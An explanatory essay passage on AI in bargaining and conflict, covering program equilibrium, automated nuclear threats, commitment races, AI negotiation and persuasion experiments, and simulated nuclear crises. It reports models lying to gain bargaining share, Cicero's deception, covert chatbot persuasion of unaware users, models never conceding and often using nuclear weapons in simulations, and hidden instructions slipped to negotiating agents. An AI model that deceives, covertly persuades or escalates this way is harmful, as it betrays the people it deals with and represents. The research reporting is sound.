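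12 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price

If both firms maximise profit, each charges 4 and earns 32. But if each owner makes its agent act as though every sale cost about 0.55, both agents charge about 4.36 and each firm earns about 33.3. Each agent's high price encourages the other to raise its own. The firms gain at the expense of their customers, who may never learn how the pricing software works.

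Whether a firm does better with an aggressive or a restrained agent depends on how its rival reacts. If the rival's best response to higher sales is to sell less, an aggressive agent can win sales from it. If the rival's best response to a higher price is to charge more too, a restrained agent leaves both firms better off. The same reasoning suggests that an automated threat works against a state that will retreat but backfires against one that will build the same machine.

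### Programs that can read each other

A rival can in principle read a computer program, whereas a person's instructions to an agent may be hard to prove. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz considers games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

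In the earlier race between two states, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each and mutual racing 2. If both states submit such a program, both hold back. If A submits anything else, B's program races and A gets at most 2. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium even if the states play only once and have no history of trust.

Tennenholtz proves the much more general result that a group of programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player by acting together. Each program carries out its part of the agreed outcome if all the programs match, and punishes any player whose program differs.

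For the two sellers, this result allows both equal and very unequal outcomes. Either seller can reduce the other's profit to zero by flooding the market with 12 units. Both could therefore use a program that sells 3 units but floods the market if the other seller's program is different. Each would earn 18, the most they can get from an equal split. But the same threat could also support an outcome in which A sells 5 and B sells 1, leaving A with 30 and B with 6. B accepts because any other program would leave it with nothing. The threat is believable because B can read A's program and see that it would flood the market. Ordinarily, B could dismiss such a threat, since carrying it out would wipe out A's profit too.

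*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* connects commitment by program to Schelling's example of a commitment device, an agent with irreversible instructions. Programs also let players make one commitment depend on another, but they don't determine which of the many possible outcomes the players will choose.

Tennenholtz's solution has both players submit exactly the same version of a program, as Oesterheld (2018) explains in *Robust program equilibrium*. The matching test is therefore fragile, because one extra space in the code would make two programs different. Programs could instead simulate each other's behaviour, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

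Large AI models are much harder to read than these short programs. Their behaviour comes from the interaction of huge numbers of weights, and Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that even very capable systems could verify one another by inspecting those weights. Researchers still mostly cannot explain the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans* from its 302 neurons. Leskelä suggests that several AI systems could jointly build a more powerful one to check their commitments, but running it might cost more than the agreements were worth. Even a fully readable system might have changed something in its surroundings before letting others inspect it.

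If Leskelä is right, early AI systems could be better than people at many tasks but still poor at making promises others can check. Releasing a model's weights would only partly help, because a rival could download the model and test how it responds to threats, but could not tell whether the same model, with the same instructions, was making the real decision.

### Perimeter and automated nuclear threats

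Nuclear powers face an extreme version of the problem Schelling described. A leader who carries out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power invites the destruction of their own country, so the target may not believe the threat. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed its leaders.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how Perimeter worked. Once someone had activated it, the system monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to use it. Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority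 but not the launch itself. Some form of it may still be active.

Perimeter was meant to deter a nuclear attack, and threats to retaliate against such an attack are already fairly believable. A state could also seize territory and announce that a computer will launch nuclear weapons if anyone intervenes. To test how people would respond to such a threat, Schwartz and Horowitz registered their hypotheses in advance and ran experiments on two samples of the British public and on 117 Members of Parliament (MPs).

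Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin had publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. People kept control of the launch in one version, while in the other Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system was switched on.

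The first survey told respondents whether a computer or Putin would make the final decision. The later experiments left this out because a real system might have an override, and the omission made them harder tests of the theory. Each member of the public saw one version, while the MPs saw both in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
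|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would launch if NATO intervened | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | Higher, but not significantly | About 9 points less support for intervening |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (28.2% against 26.3%) |

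In the first survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Even so, 42% to 47% of each group supported intervention. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, so it seemed to add little to the political backlash against an explicit nuclear threat. These attitudes were already so strong that they had little room to change.

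Schwartz and Horowitz call their evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The MPs became more willing to back down without becoming more convinced that Russia would launch. They may have felt less sure of their estimates when they imagined facing a computer they couldn't reason with, or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters.

Results for the public also suggest that belief in the threat only partly explains the effect. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz report that how credible people found the threat accounted for just over a quarter of the effect on willingness to back down. Fear of an accident could explain some of the rest among the public, but probably not among the MPs.

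The earlier version also compares both nuclear threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale of MPs' willingness to back down, making the threat explicit added 0.39 and automating it added another 0.18. But the share of MPs who supported intervention was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the vague warning, and automation accounted for about 9 of those points. In a sample of 117, 9 points is only about ten people, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

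In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz estimate the effect on the public's belief in the threat at over 13 points and call the changes in attitudes "meaningful but modest". Their survey experiments show that automation can shift opinion among people who are sure the machine exists, but not whether a cabinet would give way in a real crisis, with allies and military advisers present.

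### Bluffs and accidents

Real governments would seldom be as certain as the participants were. A state is unlikely to share its launch software, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, a state also has reason to pretend to have automated its weapons while keeping control of them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a claim of automation might be more believable from a leader who is losing a war, or from an autocrat who distrusts the army. Spies and intercepted messages might also help confirm it.

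A claim to have handed the decision to a machine could have some effect even if the target doubts it. Suppose the target thinks a leader would carry out a threat 40% of the time, while a machine would always do so. If the target sees a one in five chance that the machine is real, its estimate of the chance that the threat will be carried out rises from 40% to 52%. In the earlier game of chicken, a player does best to yield once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to stand firm, so the claim would be just enough to change the outcome. Starting from 30%, the same claim would raise the estimate only to 44%, which is too low to make the target yield.

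The machine might also launch when nobody has crossed the line. If it had a 1% chance each week of mistaking some harmless event for an attack, the chance of at least one such error in a ten-week crisis would be almost 10%. People have caught false alarms before, as a Soviet officer did in 1983. The danger of an accident may add to the pressure on the target, which can end the crisis by giving way. But the state that switched the machine on faces the same danger and has given up its last chance to stop a mistake, so neither government controls the decision to launch.

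China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have each made some public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend a binding ban on automated launch, though they accept that it might be impossible to verify. They also recommend that nuclear powers make sure their weapons can survive a first strike, because a state that fears losing both its leaders and its weapons in such a strike has the strongest defensive reason to build a system like Perimeter.

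### When both sides commit first

Schelling recognised that two commitments can be incompatible. If the buyer's agent cannot go above $16,000 and the seller's agent cannot go below $19,000, there is no sale, even though both sides would have preferred to make a deal. This is more likely when each side is slow to learn what the other has committed to. If they negotiate by letter and an offer binds its author once signed, each may sign before the other's letter arrives.

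Some researchers worry that advanced AI systems could enter a "commitment race", each trying to bind itself before its rival does. The first side to commit visibly gets better terms, so each has reason to commit early, perhaps before it has worked out what the other wants or which demands are reasonable. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and discover the conflict too late.

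Adding payoffs shows how much depends on the size of the demands. Suppose the resource is worth 100. If neither AI locks in a demand, they split it equally. If one does, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both do, they fight and get nothing. This is a game of chicken, and besides the outcomes in which exactly one of them commits, it has an equilibrium in which each commits with the same probability:

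| Demand | Chance that each AI commits | Chance of a clash | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

A technology that makes extreme demands credible could therefore leave both sides much worse off. The result also assumes that each AI correctly estimates how likely the other is to commit. If both estimate that chance at only 10%, each expects 54 from locking in a demand for 60 and 49 from waiting, so both commit and a clash is certain.

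*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, CLR, June 2026) presents a more general model that does not assume such estimates are accurate. In it, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a program to negotiate for them. At time T, both agents first know which program the other has committed to. The programs then exchange demands and state what they will do if the talks fail. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob has locked in one for 70%, the talks fail and they fall back on these plans, which may include fighting.

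Before T, each agent can commit to limits on its program, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking further and developing better ways to commit. An agent may have reason to stay ignorant. Schelling noted that a negotiator who cannot receive messages has an advantage, because no message can deter them from committing. Alice might close her channels so that Bob has nothing to gain by demanding a lot early. But Bob can do the same, and then both may commit without knowing what the other has done.

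DiGiovanni acknowledges that the model makes some large simplifications. It assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither agent has private information, and that only two agents interact at a time, and it leaves out the choices of human developers. Assuming full credibility ignores the verification problems that Leskelä describes. The model is also qualitative, so it shows how clashes could happen but not how often they would.

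### Conditional commitments and surrogate goals

One remedy is to make commitments conditional. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and it fights if they disagree. It could agree to an equal split with an identical program, but it would still fight one that insisted on 70%. Conditional commitments can prevent some fights, though Alice's would also let her take everything from a rival who always yields.

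Alternatively, both AIs could agree in advance on a fallback settlement in case their demands are incompatible. This may encourage them to make high demands. Suppose that in the example with demands for 60, a clash now leads to a settlement worth 45 to each AI instead of a fight worth nothing. Each AI then does better by committing to its demand whatever the other does, because it gets 60 rather than 50 if the other waits and 45 rather than 40 if the other commits. So both always commit and get 45, slightly less than the 48 they could expect when a clash meant fighting.

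The fallback would help if the AIs kept to their original behaviour, each committing only 20% of the time. Each could then expect 49.8. CLR studies changes of this kind, called "safe Pareto improvements", which leave every party better off whatever strategies they began with. DiGiovanni warns in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems or their human supervisors may not adopt such changes. They may already have locked in commitments that rule out the changes, or may weaken the other side's incentive to agree.

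A related idea is the surrogate goal, an extra goal of no real importance that the owner of an AI system gives it so that anyone making threats will target that goal instead of something valuable. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose a hospital's AI negotiator treats the deletion of a worthless digital token as just as bad as the deletion of patient records. An extortionist can then demand the same ransom by threatening the token. If the talks fail and the extortionist carries out the threat, the patient records are unharmed.

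The AI must give in to threats against the token as readily as it would to threats against the records. The extortionist will go back to threatening the records if the AI gives in less readily over the token, and the hospital will pay more ransoms if it gives in more readily. The extortionist must also know about the surrogate goal and believe that it guides the AI's decisions, which is again a problem because large models are hard to interpret.

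Safe Pareto improvements are meant to make conflict less harmful without changing either side's bargaining power. The hospital may therefore pay as much ransom as before, and a government facing a rival's automated weapons may have to make the same concessions.

The theory is also unsettled. In April 2025, a forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligence could resist a rival's pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Later that month, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument and instead made the narrower claim that the scheme might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

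## Whether AI agents outdo people in bargaining, persuasion and crises

Even a believable threat gets a negotiator little if they misjudge how much to demand. An AI agent with enough bargaining skill could win better terms for its owner without a larger army or a binding commitment. To test for this skill, researchers have compared agents with people, with weaker agents and with the best play that game theory allows. Success in one comparison doesn't guarantee success in another, since an agent might beat every rival program but lose to an experienced diplomat, or beat the diplomat but miss half of what both sides could have gained.

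### Bargaining against people

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 against business students at the end of a negotiation course. It measured each side's share of the "pie", the total the two sides gain from a deal compared with their fallbacks. In 68 sessions negotiating the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie on average. If a seller would accept no less than $200,000 and a buyer would pay up to $230,000, a buyer who took that share would pay about $211,900, compared with $215,000 under an even split.

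The students did better when they negotiated over more than price. In 40 sessions about a job offer, where both sides could gain by trading one term for another, they took 53.8% of the total value, though that lead could be due to chance. They had just been trained in this kind of negotiation.

GPT-5 was always the buyer in the property sessions, so some of its lead may have come from the role. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites a study by Hasija and Castillo in which AI agents did better as buyers than as suppliers.

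Zhu and colleagues also had students bargain with students, and models with copies of themselves, over a similar job offer. Pairs of students achieved 87% of the maximum combined value and pairs of GPT-5 agents 96%, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved only 80%. Models tended to take a larger share when they lied more than their opponents, and a smaller share when they had a better reputation. Both effects were small, with a typical difference in lying or reputation associated with a change of about 2 percentage points. A firm that deals with the same suppliers every year might lose more from a reputation for lying than it gains on each contract.

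People also treat a machine differently from a person. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which two players took turns proposing how to divide 100 points, for up to three rounds. Each round of delay cut the value of a point by 40% for the first player and 60% for the second.

Two selfish players would agree in the first round. In the third round, the first player could claim everything, which is worth 36 points at the start. To avoid that, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the second round and keep 40, which are worth 16 at the start. The first player can therefore offer 16 at the start and keep 84.

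Real players usually depart from this prediction, partly because they care about fairness. Fu and colleagues found that people offered less to a GPT-based agent than to another person. Telling people that a human might receive the agent's earnings did not significantly raise their offers, but it did make them more willing to accept unfair offers from the agent. An owner who sends an AI agent to negotiate may therefore get worse opening offers than one who sends a person.

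Earlier results were less favourable to AI. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested smaller models and found them less strategic than people. People held firm for long stretches and then conceded in bursts, while GPT-4.1-mini conceded at an almost constant pace. Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The outcomes mostly resembled those of bargaining between people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only numerical offers.

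### A stronger agent against a weaker one

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude beforehand what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

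For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as seller and paid $2.45 less as buyer than a Haiku agent. The average price was about $20, so Opus's advantage was roughly an eighth of the price in either role. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets without telling them which model had acted for them. On a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least that favourable to Opus would occur about 17% of the time.

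Outside an experiment, a seller sees only one result. Someone whose bike fetches $38 has no $65 sale to compare it with.

Anthropic's volunteers were trading cheap goods with colleagues, and all their agents came from one company. When agents come from different developers, the stronger model does not always win. Liang and Xu had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate with one another. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable, but as a seller it kept only 27% of the gains against other companies' models. Google's Gemini took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%.

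Having a weaker agent can cost more in business. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that weaker seller agents earned up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equals. One buyer's agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone, although the buyer had hoped to spend $500.

Evidence is mixed on how much an owner's instructions matter. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to haggle hard had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, likewise found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. But Walsh, in an article for MIT Sloan, describes a competition between people who wrote instructions for AI negotiators in which the instructions made a clear difference. Warm agents tended to do better. Aggressive ones could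 get good terms when they reached a deal, but their talks failed more often.

### Agents against the best possible play

An agent can beat a person or another agent and still get less than it could have. Liang and Xu tested nine models in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which only the buyer knew the demand for the product. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a kind of Nash equilibrium in which each side also revises its beliefs rationally as offers arrive.

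The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, ignoring delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. If delay reduces the gains, this slowness wastes 21% to 34% of what was possible. Liang and Xu treat that assumed reduction as a stress test rather than an estimate, and a round between machines may take only seconds.

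The weakest models signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. An owner of a weak model could catch such mistakes with a simple program that checks each contract's profit before the model signs.

The largest influence on how the agents divided the gains was how patient Liang and Xu told them to be. A model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982 explains why patience matters. Two sides take turns to propose a division, and each values a deal one round later at only a fraction of the same deal now. If that fraction is δ₁ for the side that proposes first and δ₂ for the other, the first side gets

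(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

With both fractions at 0.9, the share is 53%. If the first side's owner instructs its agent to bargain as though the fraction were 0.95, the share rises to 69%, provided the other side knows of the instruction and believes it. This is another example of strategic delegation. The owner still bears the true cost of any delay, so making the agent too patient can leave the owner worse off.

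Some weaknesses have less to do with time. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side cared about most. The agents described these priorities accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. A good human landlord who learns that a tenant badly needs to move in early will ask for something in exchange for the early date, such as a higher rent. The agents often gave the other side what it wanted without getting something they valued in return. Opening offers influenced the final deal more than either side's priorities did. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made their individual moves look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

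A program built for one kind of negotiation can also beat a general language model. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and custom statistical agents in the same trading game. When each group played among itself, people and language models gained about the same overall. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, although other players often rejected these.

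### Who lets the agent decide

A skilled agent helps its owner only if the owner uses it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, where each player valued the colours differently. In one game the players had an adviser that suggested offers, in another a coach that commented on their own offers, and in a third a delegate that could trade for them. All three ran on the same system, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players chose on each turn whether to use the help.

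More players preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own in all three games, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored them.

When some players delegated, the players who traded for themselves gained 21.6% more, because better offers were available. The people who delegated may have gained too, but Zhu and colleagues call that evidence only suggestive. In the property sale in *PieArena*, by contrast, every dollar GPT-5 saved came from the student. Whether a skilled agent threatens the other side therefore depends partly on whether the negotiation offers gains that people had missed.

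### Persuasion, open and covert

A negotiator who cannot offer more can still try to change what the other side believes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI models and several groups of people argue for British policy positions in written conversations with participants. The participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

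| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | How much further AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

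The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. For both people and AI, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making false claims.

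AI also outdid people at raising money, at least in small amounts. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with participants who had a neutral chat, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

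Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero.

All these participants had agreed to a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on users who had not. They built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 people for everyday use. With some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted a separate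 group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. Even after the team gave it economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the targeted users never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. This explains only part of the gap between covert and open persuasion. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, they moved by an average of about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. In most covert conversations, the chatbot mentioned basic income only in passing, so users didn't hear a sustained argument. The comparison also somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, before any of it could fade.

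A government that secretly used popular chatbots to soften a rival population's position before a negotiation would therefore probably achieve little. It might achieve much more if it could get people to sit through an open argument, but few people volunteer for that. Diplomats are an exception, because listening to the other side is part of their job.

### Simulated crises

In a military crisis, the two sides bargain while each can harm the other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead fictional nuclear-armed states against one another in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an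 accident.

Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply.

A deadline reversed the ranking of the models. Excluding the three games in which a model played a copy of itself, the results were:

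| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline that its opponents learned to escalate against it safely, but with a deadline it waited and then attacked. In one game it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini came to treat its threats as empty. On the 19th turn it chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. The change resembles the last round of the repeated AGI race, when neither country has to fear later punishment.

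GPT-5.2 played only four games against other models without a deadline, which is a small sample. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the story may account for some of the change. Every opponent was another model, so the win rates don't show how these systems would fare against people.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a much larger test, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models from the United States and China for advice on 151 expert-written scenarios instead of having them play a whole crisis. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation. In those, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers,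 and nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

These models look much more cautious than Payne's. One reason may be that they answered a single question, without an opponent who had been raising the stakes for ten turns. Their caution doesn't show whether models will concede, because on the escalation questions they could decline to escalate but not concede.

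Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the possible answers in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even a model with an 85% chance of giving its usual answer each time would give five matching answers only about 44% of the time, so the models were less erratic than the 43% suggests. But a president who asked such a model once would still have roughly a one in seven chance of getting an answer other than its usual one. The advice also changed with details unrelated to the military situation. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the state they were advising was North Korea. Three models recommended them more often when the prompt included extra sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike.

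Earlier work compared AI with experienced people. In 2022 Cicero, a system from Meta, played the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and then move in secret. Zhu and colleagues say such systems perform at a human level in Diplomacy, and Payne says they also showed a worrying tendency to deceive. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues put language models and national-security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed with the scenario.

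### What carries over to talks between states

Companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which may bargain or advise differently. A better model would not remove the other differences between these experiments and diplomacy.

The experiments most resemble routine business deals. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. These negotiations take place in writing, their aims are easy to state as numbers, and an advantage of a few per cent adds up over many contracts. A small supplier that uses a cheaper agent to negotiate with such a buyer is in much the same position as the employees whom Haiku represented, and may be just as unaware of the disadvantage.

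Between states, power usually limits what skill can achieve. In the earlier dispute over territory, both sides preferred peace to war if A got between 40% and 60% of the land. A negotiator who won 60.3% of that range, the share GPT-5 won against the students, would get A about 52% of the land instead of 50%. Automating A's army raised A's share to 72.5%. Skill matters more when the range is wide. If two nuclear powers would both accept any division rather than fight, the same negotiator would win about 60% of the land. But settling such a dispute may depend on which side will risk more, and agents that never concede could be dangerous there. In the game of chicken, an adviser that always recommends standing firm does well against a cautious opponent, but if both sides follow such an adviser, they get the worst outcome.

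Slow talks would remove much of AI's advantage in persuasion. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' research typically spent about 14 minutes on a whole conversation, while a foreign ministry can spend a week checking a single message. The ministry can also check messages with its own AI, in which case the quality of each side's system may matter more than the skill of its diplomats.

Secrecy makes delegation harder. Liang and Xu gave their agents the payoff formulas, and Anthropic's employees told theirs what they were willing to pay. A government would have to tell its agent which concessions it was secretly prepared to make. Anthropic warns that an opponent might trick an agent into revealing such information or slip it hidden instructions, and Walsh reports that hidden instructions can be highly effective between AI negotiators. A single such leak could lose a government more than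 a skilled agent would gain. Governments' aims are also less clear than those of a player with a score sheet. In *Project Swap*, after a five-minute chat, agents ranked pairs of books in the same order as their owners only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic concludes that this limited knowledge of owners' preferences held the market back more than poor trading did. A cabinet divided over what it wants would be even harder to represent.

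Diplomats also have less authority than the agents in *Project Deal*, which could close a sale by themselves. A diplomat's agreement usually needs approval at home. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz leave Russia out of their count. Officials can keep such a pledge and still ask a model to draw up the options. If those options never include a concession, the people in charge may not consider one, even if they are free of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily.

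## How competition for speed takes people out of decisions

A government can promise to keep people in control of its weapons, but those people need time to check what a machine recommends. If a rival's machines fire without waiting for human review, the delay puts the government at a disadvantage. A game with invented numbers illustrates how two armed forces can both give up human review although both would rather keep it.

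### The speed game

Armed forces A and B each decide whether a person must approve every strike or machines may act alone. A side that automates while its rival keeps human review gains 5 points from being faster, and the rival loses 5. If both automate, neither is faster. Unreviewed machines also make mistakes, such as shelling a patrol that has already turned back. Each side that automates causes accidents with an expected harm of 8 points, which the two sides share equally.

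| | B keeps review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 0, 0 | −9, 1 |
| **A automates** | 1, −9 | −8, −8 |

If A alone automates, it gains 5 and bears 4 of the accident costs, which leaves it with 1. B loses 5 and bears the other 4, which leaves it with −9. If B automates as well, it does slightly better, at −8. This is another prisoner's dilemma, because automating is each side's best choice whatever the other does, but both end at −8 instead of the 0 they would get if neither automated.

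Each side is really comparing two numbers. Automating is worth 5, either as an advantage gained or as a disadvantage avoided, and it costs 4, the side's share of the accidents its own machines cause. The rival's accidents don't affect the choice because a side suffers them whatever it does. A side therefore automates if

speed gain > its share of its own accidents × their total cost

If each side bore three quarters of the harm from its own accidents, it would lose 6 by automating, and both sides would keep human review. They would also keep it if speed were worth only 2.

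Verified limits can work even with the original numbers. Suppose both sides promise to keep human review, and a side that catches the other cheating automates too, before the cheater has gained anything. Cheating then yields 1 if the rival misses it and −8 if the rival notices, so its expected value is negative once the rival has more than a one in nine chance of noticing. If speed were worth 20, a successful cheat would yield 16, and the rival would need more than a two in three chance of noticing to deter it. Weak inspection could therefore protect an agreement when the advantage from cheating is small, but not when that advantage would decide a war.

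### Fear of losing quickly

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the experiments on automated nuclear threats, has studied the same pressure. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* outlines a talk on how autonomous weapons could affect arms races and deterrence. It focuses on two features of these weapons, faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices, which correspond roughly to the 5 and the 8 in the speed game. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warns that fighting at machine speed can lead to a quicker defeat as well as a faster victory.

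Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers how this fear could affect nuclear powers. A government that might lose a conventional war within hours may doubt that it would have time to think through a decision about nuclear weapons. It could prepare to launch them as soon as sensors indicate an attack, or authorise lower-ranking commanders in advance to do so. Haste also makes leaders more likely to rely on intuition instead of deliberation.

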